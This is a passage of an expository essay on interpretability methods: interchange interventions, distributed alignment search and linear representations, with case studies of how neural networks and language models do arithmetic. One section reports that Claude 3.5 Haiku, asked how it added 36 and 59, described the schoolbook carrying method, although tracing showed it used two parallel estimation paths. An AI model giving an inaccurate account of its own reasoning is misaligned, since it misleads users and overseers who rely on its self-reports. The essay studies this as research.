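| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Alike |
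| Source (1,0,1,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Alike |
| Base with h1 and h2 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Not alike |

In the procedure, the corresponding swap takes B1 = 0 from the source and keeps B2 = 1 from the base, so C is 0. The network also outputs 0, as the procedure predicts, even though 0 is the wrong answer for (1,1,0,0) and neither input produces it without the swap.

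The prediction holds for all 256 combinations of base and source. The k units depend on h1 and h2 only through their sum, which is 0 if the source's first pair matches and 1 otherwise.

Setting h1 and h2 to arbitrary values would give different results. No input makes both of them 1. If they were both set to 1 in the base run, the map would translate this as "same" because they are equal, but y would be 0.02 and the answer "not alike". The theory therefore allows the map to be undefined for states that no input produces. Interchange interventions keep each group in a state the map covers because they copy its values from a real run. The edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome used a calculated value instead.

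### Variables without a unit of their own

Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

H1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2

H2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

The answer is "true" if H1 + H2 is more than 1.8, which happens only for (1,1), where the sum is 1.88. The procedure copies the inputs into two variables, V1 and V2, and outputs "true" if both are 1.

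Suppose an observer matches V1 with H1 and V2 with H2. With (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, swapping V1 should change the answer to "true". But H1 is 0.60 on the source and H2 is 0.94 on the base, and their sum, 1.54, is too small to produce that answer. The other 15 combinations of base and source give the predicted output. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the predicted output, here 15 out of 16, or 94%. A network that always answered "false" would get 75%. Because of the one failure, the procedure is not an exact abstraction under this map.

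The problem is that each unit mixes both inputs. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the weights rotate the point (x1, x2) by 20°. Rotating the activations back describes the state of the same network in new coordinates, Y1 and Y2, which equal x1 and x2. The experimenter can now swap Y1 instead of H1. The swap changes the base's (0,1) to (1,1). Rotating this forward again gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the answer is "true". All 16 swaps of Y1 work.

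In this example the weights reveal the right angle. For a trained network, researchers can search for it with a method called distributed alignment search:

1. They train the network and then freeze its weights.
2. They write down a procedure, choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates to give each variable.
3. They run a base and a source input up to that layer, rotate both sets of activations, copy one variable's coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back and let the network finish.
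4. They compare the output with the procedure's output after the corresponding swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring the two closer.
5. After many such adjustments, they measure the interchange-intervention accuracy.

The search never changes the network, and it must use the same rotation for every pair of inputs. Coordinates that aren't assigned to any variable keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these coordinates as a separate subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

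### Finding the comparisons in a trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality. The objects were random lists of numbers, and the networks answered correctly even for objects that were not in the training data. The researchers then tested the networks for three procedures, each of which solves the task perfectly. The first makes both comparisons before the final step. The second makes only the first comparison separately and does everything else at once. The third only copies the first object and does all the computation in the final step.

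The table gives the highest accuracy for each procedure over several sizes of network and subspace. Chance is about 50%.

| What the procedure holds before its final step | Rotated, layer 1 | Rotated, layer 2 | Rotated, layer 3 | Whole units, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 67% | 53% | 73% |
| First comparison only | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% |
| First object | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% |

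In the first layer, the results of the two comparisons could be swapped, but they were almost never held in separate units. The next layer's weighted sums can draw on a quantity spread over 16 units as easily as on one held in a single unit, so there is little pressure in training to keep variables in separate units. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that tests on single units assume this separation and can therefore miss variables.

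A network that fits the procedure with both comparisons should also fit the procedure with only the first, which is a weaker requirement. Yet in the networks with 16 units per layer, the best accuracy was 100% for both comparisons and 90% for the first alone. The search probably missed the best rotation for the first alone. Low accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against a procedure than high accuracy is for it.

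The high scores also need some caution, because they are the best of three searches and come from the same swaps that the searches used to adjust the rotation. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers, which leaves some room for fitting the data by luck. The researchers checked this with untrained networks, which had random weights and answered no better than chance. The search couldn't raise the accuracy of small untrained networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search through. The perfect scores came from small networks, so luck is unlikely to explain them.

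They also applied the method to BERT, an early language model, testing it on pairs of sentences. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The procedure has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word ("taxi" in this example) implies the second ("car"). In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, the accuracy was 100%.

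But this result does not show that BERT had already computed how the two words were related. Within the coordinates assigned to that relation, the researchers found a second rotation that separated out the identity of the first word. Swapping that part alone gave the predicted answers up to 98% of the time. The coordinates held the two words separately, and later layers could still have been comparing them. In the equality networks, a search for the first object within the coordinates for "the first pair matches" gave only chance accuracy. As far as a rotation could show, the network had kept the relation and discarded the objects.

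In the hand-built network, swapping the inputs x1 and x2 instead of h1 and h2 also gives the predicted answer every time, even though the network has not yet compared x1 with x2. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that any information about the relation that the later layers use passes through the chosen coordinates, but not whether the comparison happens before or after them. Determining which requires a further test, such as the second rotation.

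Later work applied the method to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca, using a version that also learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used distributed alignment search to study arithmetic in Llama.

### Reading a variable and changing it

Probing is an older method that involves no intervention. Researchers record activations for many inputs and train a small classifier to predict a variable from those activations. If the classifier can predict from a hidden layer whether the first pair matches, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it.

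Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for which this happens. One variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches, but no other part of the circuit uses it. Another variable, D2, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the circuit outputs D2. A probe would predict "the first pair matches" from D1 without error, just as it would from h1 and h2 in the hand-built network. An interchange intervention distinguishes the circuit from that network. Swapping D1 never changes the circuit's answer, whereas under the procedure the answer should change whenever the first pair matches in one input but not in the other. If the inputs differ in this way half the time, the accuracy is 50%.

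The same paper gives three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. Probing addresses only the first condition. In the worked example, the swap also addressed the other two. With h1 and h2 at (1,0), the network treated an identical pair as different and gave the wrong answer one would expect from that mistake.

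Interchange interventions also reveal more than switching units off. In the hand-built network, setting h1 and h2 to zero gives them the value that corresponds to "same", so the network is wrong on every input whose first pair differs. An observer would learn that these units matter, but not what they stand for. Evidence from damage had the same weakness in Davies's nutrient example.

However, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that the accuracy score uses only the procedure's output under the swap. The score does not check the variables or the steps between them. Two procedures that predict the same outputs for all the swaps therefore get the same score, even if their inner workings differ.

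### Why researchers usually allow only linear maps

A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, but most researchers use only these, usually citing the linear representation hypothesis. This hypothesis says that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. On this view, a feature's value is how far the activations extend in its direction.

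The linear representation hypothesis became popular through word embeddings. Subtracting the embedding of "queen" from that of "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that such findings depend heavily on the test. One well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on analogies of this kind and under 30% on a larger collection. The survey also distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak form, that some are. A single exception refutes the strong form, but the weak form is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can reply that the exception wasn't one of the features they meant.

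A better reason for linear maps is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums. If a weighted sum recovers a variable, the next layer can recover it in the same way, so the variable is in a form that the network can readily use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that many networks regularly rescale their activations, which may favour storing variables as directions because rescaling leaves a direction unchanged. It also cites repeated success in finding single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and in changing behaviour by moving activations along them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its number of units, even if the network has to read every feature linearly.

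The other main reason is that a freer map could itself carry out steps of the procedure that the network doesn't. In the circuit with the idle D1, for example, let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B1 and B2 then have the right values for every input. To swap B1, the experimenter translates both runs into B1 and B2, makes the swap and translates back. Translating back recalculates D2, so the output changes exactly as the procedure predicts. The circuit passes the test only because the map makes a comparison that the circuit never makes. No linear map can do this, since no weighted sum of D1 and D2 can separate the cases where they are equal from those where they differ.

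Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, every network passes the test for every procedure if the map is unrestricted. They also repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map. Maps that kept the original units did worst. Linear maps reproduced the earlier pattern, with accuracy falling sharply in the third layer. Non-linear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers for the procedure with both comparisons. So the finding that the comparisons are available in the first layer and gone by the third holds only if the maps are restricted to linear ones.

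Researchers had a similar argument earlier about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's internal states. A powerful enough probe can work out the variable from the raw input, so its success shows little about the network, while a very simple one may miss information that is there. They never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Intervening on a state shows whether it affects the output, but doesn't settle how complicated the translation of that state should be allowed to be.

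### The exceptions

A linear map may fail to find a variable that a network uses but stores non-linearly. In one apparent case, the result depended on which variable researchers probed for. They trained a language model on records of games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs, and tried to read the board from its activations. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for "black or white" were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for "mine or yours", where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move, reached 99%. To work out a disc's colour from "mine or yours", you also need to know whose turn it is, since a disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or yours and I am playing white. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between D1 and D2, which no weighted sum can make, so the linear probes for colour did poorly.

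Days of the week and months of the year are milder exceptions. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, their representations lie on a circle, so Sunday is next to Monday. A single direction cannot represent position on a circle, because moving along it never leads back to the start. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane's two coordinates. Such cases count against the claim that every feature is one direction, but distributed alignment search can still handle them because it can give a variable as many coordinates as the variable needs.

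The clearest exception for linear maps comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. In what they called onion representations, the direction of a pattern shows the symbol and its size shows the position. Suppose a symbol in first position adds 1 along its own direction and a symbol in second position adds 0.1. The sequence "a b" then gives 1 along the direction for "a" and 0.1 along the direction for "b", while "a a" gives 1.1 along the direction for "a". Changing only the second symbol requires removing 0.1 from one direction and adding it to another, and those directions depend on the symbols. No fixed set of coordinates belongs to the second position, so no rotation can isolate it.

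In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. The 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists non-linear representations in such models, but it counts circles among them, so the disagreement is partly about what "linear" means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but still recommends linear methods for the many features they approximate well.

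Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs. Researchers must also state whether they are claiming that the feature is present in linear form or that the network uses it. So even if a linear map works for gender in the last layer of one model, that doesn't justify using one for the carried digit in the middle of another. Researchers should be particularly careful with numbers, because the survey lists several language models in which the numbers in two-digit sums lie along a spiral.

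## How trained networks do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test case for these methods because the rule is exact and researchers can list the rival procedures in advance. Carrying, counting up and looking the sum up in a table all give 85 for 47 + 38, but they go through different intermediate states, which researchers can look for in a network. They have done this since 2023, first in small networks trained only on addition and later in language models that learn it from text, and have found that most of these networks use methods not taught in school.

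### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 rounds of training, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorisation can't explain the jump, because the sums on which the network improved were not in its training data.

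Nanda and colleagues used the weights to work out a procedure that treats numbers as angles. In the steps below, w is the angle that stands for 1, which would be 30° on a 12-hour clock.

1. Place both numbers on a circle, a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Find the point for their sum with two identities from trigonometry: cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb.
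3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which equals cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc, and choose the answer with the highest score.

For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the angles are 300° and 90°, so the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the point at 30°, or one o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the last step to winding the clock back by c hours. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7 gets −1.

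With 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network avoids this by using five circles. A step of 1 turns the hand by 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn, but it scores −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong answer gets 1.4.

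Several kinds of evidence support this interpretation. The embeddings of the inputs vary in waves with only six noticeable frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights from the hidden units to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues combined the hidden activations as those weights do, they recovered the identities. For the first frequency, one combination came to 44.6 × cos wa × cos wb − 43.6 × sin wa × sin wb, while in the identity the two coefficients are equal. A multiple of cos w(a + b) accounted for 93% of that combination's variation, and the fits for the other nine combinations were at least as good.

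They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its error much larger, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. In another experiment, they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values calculated from waves of a single frequency. The error rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. This is a more demanding test than switching units off, because the network would have done worse if the formulas had left out anything important.

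It is unusually easy to establish that this network fits its rule, because a tester can try all 12,769 sums, which leaves no untested ones for Kripke's sceptic to exploit. There is also good evidence that angle addition guides the network, since states corresponding to cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) help to produce the answer to every sum. Nothing suggests that the network stores the identities as items. Its embeddings do amount to a stored table, which it uses for every sum, but that table only lists the positions of the numbers on the circles. The instruction for combining those positions exists only in the connections between units.

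Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400 of training, the network's error hardly changed on the training sums or on the others. But over those rounds, removing the five frequencies damaged its answers on the training sums more and more. The network was moving from memory to angle addition while its answers stayed much the same, so they revealed little about the change.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that the networks did not all use the same procedure. They called the procedure described above the "clock". It requires multiplying cos wa by cos wb, which a transformer can do using attention, the mechanism that controls how much information passes from each position in the input. In one network, they held attention constant so that this stage could only add the two points together, and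 the network still learned the task.

They named its procedure the pizza. It takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the average for 10 + 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. For 12 + 1, which has the same sum, it is (0.93, 0.25), also at 15°. For 6 + 7 it is (−0.93, −0.25), on the same line but on the other side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which slice of the pizza the average falls in. In general, the average is

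cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This has half the required angle. The network can roughly double it using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is fairly close to cos 2t. Units that replace negative totals with zero can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The resulting score for an answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c). It differs from the clock's score only in the first factor, which is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the pizza method can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 with a single circle. A network can solve this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on the next.

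Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the procedures apart. Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b, so it should be low for a pizza. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores change when each of the two embeddings changes slightly. It should be close to 100% for a pizza, which uses both in the same way, and lower for a clock, where the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

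| | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

They also isolated single circles in the first network. The pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

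The scores are the kind of further evidence Quine asked for. Both networks give the same answers, but one scores the right answer by a smaller margin over the others when the numbers are far apart. An observer could measure this without looking inside the network, as long as they could see its scores as well as its answers.

Not every network fell into one class or the other. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, they found a fairly sharp transition between the two classes and signs of hybrids. The embeddings formed clean circles in only 34% of their one-layer transformers.

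### A correction and a common template

Later work suggests that the two kinds of network are more alike than they first appeared. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained both of Zhong's designs along with networks that have no attention. They examined the total that each hidden unit receives before it replaces negative values with zero. In the first hidden layer, this is nearly always a wave in a plus a wave in b:

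cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that vary from unit to unit.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) shows that if φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the layer depends on the inputs only through cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average. It also shows that if the shifts are unrelated, the layer receives the positions of both numbers separately. The network has not yet added the angles in either case, as a clock should have done by this stage.

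Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined hundreds of trained networks. Those with ordinary attention, the supposed clocks, had mostly equal shifts, as did the supposed pizzas. One network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock had the pizza's disc in its first hidden layer. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two earlier measures over every combination of inputs and answer, neither measure always distinguished the two designs.

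Their figures don't fully support their conclusion that both designs implement the same algorithm. By their own statistics, the difference in gradient symmetricity between the designs is very strong, and a few units in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum of the angles. They also compared the shapes of representations instead of swapping states, so their results are better evidence of what the first hidden layer receives than of how later steps use it.

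This leaves the interpretation by Nanda and colleagues largely intact, because it did not specify how the computation is divided between attention and the hidden layer. The hidden activations still contain the cosine and sine of the summed angle, but the more specific claim that attention has already produced them seems wrong. An interpretation can therefore identify a network's intermediate results correctly while misdescribing how the network computes them.

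McCracken and colleagues also proposed a more abstract procedure that covers all these networks. It is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder fits 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second fits 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

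A prime such as 113 has no smaller divisors to provide such clues, but the circles provide approximate ones. On the circle where each step of 1 turns the hand by 14/113 of a turn, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours. A unit on this circle that raises the score of the answer 7 also raises the scores of 15 and 23, but slightly less. Units on other circles raise the scores of other lists of answers, and only the right answer scores well on every circle. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the others, and they found that trained networks use about that many.

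So whether the clock and the pizza are one procedure or two depends partly on how detailed the description is. "Add up approximate clues from several circles" describes more networks than either the clock or the pizza does, but it doesn't predict whether the scores depend on the difference between a and b. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities outside transformers, in an image-generating network that had learned modular addition from pictures.

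### Language models and their heuristics

Language models learn ordinary addition along with thousands of other things, and nobody selects the sums they train on. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. They replaced activations with values from other sums and found a circuit that accounts for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on simple arithmetic. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the units there, were mainly responsible for making the right answer more likely.

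Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. In 226 − 68, for example, one unit is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units may respond because the first number is even or one of the two numbers lies in a certain range. Each unit adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and sorted 91% of the most important units into types like these.

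To test the interpretation, the researchers switched off all the units of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which that type applied, and by less on other sums. For individual sums, switching off the units that should matter did much more harm than switching off the same number of other important units. The classification therefore predicts where damage will occur, which is better evidence for the interpretation than damage alone.

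But the classification is fairly loose. The researchers acknowledge that they devised the types after inspecting the activations. They assigned a unit to a type if the sums that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the sums that should activate it. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) automated the search for such rules in GPT-J and two other models. Disabling the activations they identified eliminated at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers. Yet over all the tasks they studied, they found a reliable if-then rule for only 399 of 1,749 influential activations.

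The heuristics also help to explain the models' mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristics gave the right answer less total support on sums Llama3-8B got wrong than on sums it got right, even though slightly more heuristics applied to the former. Some units fail to activate on sums that fit their pattern, and others activate but add little support for the right answer.

### Numbers on a helix

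Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, they found that nine quantities describe the representation of a number well: the number itself, and its cosine and sine on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, or spiral. For example, 47 and 57 have the same position on the circle of 10 because they end in the same digit, but they lie at different points along the line.

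"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports a test of the helix by intervention. The researchers gave GPT-J a sum with a wrong first number, replaced that number's internal state with the state that the helix formula predicts for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real state for the right number. A standard statistical summary with the same number of coordinates raised the score by 6.13, and a formula with powers of the number instead of waves raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

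This is good evidence that the models use a helix to represent the numbers they add. But the statistical summary did better than the helix on other tasks (multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0), so the representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then argue that the models add by the clock procedure. In their account of GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. Their main evidence is that a helix for a + b fits the state at the last position well, and that inserting the fitted state strongly affects the answer.

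But a helix for the answer doesn't show how the model got the answer. If a model looked up 47 + 38 in a table and then represented 85 the way it represents every other number, it would also have a helix for 85, and inserting a different helix would still change its output. The experiments establish the form of the inputs and the result, and they narrow down which layers compute the result. They don't show how those layers compute it, which is roughly the same gap that allowed the small networks to be mistaken for clocks.

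The helix and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same thing. A unit that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to a particular last digit follows a wave with a period of 10. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be following the line, or a long wave that rises above zero only in that range. Nikankin and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that wave-like features are only part of the mechanism and that heuristics rely on them. The helix would then describe the units' input, and the heuristics would describe how individual units respond to it. The remaining dispute is whether the units are arranged regularly enough for a single formula to cover all of them.

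### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described another arrangement in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing out any working. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model, traced how that network's features influenced one another, and checked the resulting diagrams by intervening on the original model.

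They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, and has features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favour answers ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method doesn't need to represent a carried 1, because the rough estimate already includes the extra ten.

An interchange intervention could show whether a model uses the two paths or carries. Suppose an experimenter replaced the state for the last digits with the state from a sum whose last digits are 1 and 1. A model that carried would have 2 in the units column and nothing to carry, so it would add 3 and 5 and answer 82. A model with the two paths would combine an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 2 and answer 92.

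Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Their diagrams describe the imitation network, so they are hypotheses about Claude until an intervention confirms them. However, they found that the same addition circuitry is active in very different contexts, which suggests that the model has a common factor of the kind Davies's criterion requires.

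When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them internally. The two skills could then develop separately, and training would not force the model's explanations to match its internal method.

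The model is almost the reverse of Quine's native speakers, who follow their grammar without being able to state it. It can state the rule of carrying, so it must have that rule in some form, and it may be true in a sense that it stores the rule. But the stored rule doesn't guide its addition when it answers immediately, just as a grammar book stored on a computer doesn't guide programs that never open it. If the model writes out the working column by column before answering, the answer may well depend on the carries it has written, and that requires a separate investigation.

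### When heuristics amount to a rule

In Llama3-8B, the 3,200 most important units for addition handle about half a million possible sums with results up to 1,000, so each unit must contribute to many of them. A bag of heuristics is therefore not a lookup table. The title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* encourages readers to treat it as a failure to learn addition, but this sharing of units is a reason to be cautious about that reading.

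The model may still have an algorithm, since narrow clues can combine into an exact procedure. The last digit of a sum and an estimate less than 5 away from the sum determine the answer. The modular networks also combine many units that each favour a list of candidates, and researchers readily credit them with an algorithm. Even the schoolbook method needs a table of single-digit sums, and it differs from Claude's two paths mainly in how it gets the tens.

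A better reason for hesitation is that the heuristics are irregular. Three steps and five frequencies predict nearly everything about how the modular network scores its answers. The description of a language model's arithmetic is so far a list of thousands of conditions, many of them only roughly true of the units they describe. If a unit responds to most even numbers but not to 226, no short description of the whole model will predict that, and the model makes its mistakes at these exceptions. The more exceptions the description includes, the closer it comes to just listing what the model does.

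By Davies's criterion, these models tacitly know some partial rules, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5". The criterion doesn't support crediting them with the rule of carrying, because nobody has found a component in them that supplies the extra ten in every sum that needs one. Whether their answers fit addition as a whole depends on the model and the range of numbers. On sums of two numbers below 100, Llama3.1-8B was right 98% of the time and GPT-J 80.5%. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and later models may add differently.

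The way numbers enter a network could matter as much as the network's size. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied receive a number such as 226 as a single item, so they have no separate digits to line up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models which read one digit at a time might give different results. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer only to add numbers with a fixed number of digits. It handled the digits in parallel streams, using different methods for different positions, and it had a high error on one rare kind of sum, which they could explain from its procedure. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, then trained a transformer for the same task and could verify its whole procedure, including the rare cases. It has no known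 failures. So a transformer can learn a complete and general procedure for adding numbers of a given length, at least when addition is all it has to learn.

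## Whether every network implements every algorithm

The researchers who found circles, heuristics and parallel paths inside networks assumed that a network carries out some procedures and not others. Around 1990 the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle challenged this assumption, arguing that an observer with enough freedom in interpreting a system's physical states can find any procedure in almost anything. In 2025 computer scientists proved a similar result about neural networks, using the definition of causal abstraction that interpretability researchers rely on.

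### A rock and a wall

Putnam's claim concerned finite automata, which have a fixed set of states and a table showing which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's 1988 construction with the example of an automaton that receives no input and alternates between two states, A and B.

1. Choose a rock and a period of time, say from 12:00 to 12:07.
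2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s1 be the collection of all the exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second, and so on. These collections don't overlap, because the rock's surroundings keep changing it and it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
3. Let a be the state of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let b be the state of being in s2, s4 or s6.
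4. Translate a as A and b as B. The rock now goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton's table requires.

The same method works for other sequences. Column addition of 47 and 38 starts with the two numbers, goes on to "5 written, 1 carried" and ends with "85 written". If these stages translate the rock's first three minutes, the rock has added 47 and 38 by carrying. Putnam used the construction against functionalism, since a rock that implements every automaton would also implement whichever one is supposed to make a mind. The same conclusion would make attributions of rules to networks worthless, because they would be true of everything. (Putnam can draw up his translation only after the rock has run its course, and the philosopher Jack Copeland objected to mappings made after the event.)

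Searle gives a shorter version of the argument in his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He suggests that the wall behind him is running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program. His main point is that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". A voltage is a 1 only for someone who treats it as a 1, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks of it.

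### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a single run of the automaton. A system implements an automaton only if it would make every transition in the automaton's table. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock's molecules would have moved differently, and Putnam's construction doesn't show that the rock would still have ended up in b. Most tables also contain transitions that don't come up on a given run, and Putnam assigns no physical states to those. The rock that "added" 47 and 38 would have done nothing different if the problem had been 47 + 31, which requires no carrying.

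Chalmers then repairs the argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably runs through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states stand for the automaton's run from one starting state. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run from some state that the first run missed, and so on until every state of the automaton has a counterpart. All the transitions are now reliable, including those that never happen. Chalmers accepts that such a system implements every automaton without inputs, and concludes that these automata are too simple to describe anything of interest.

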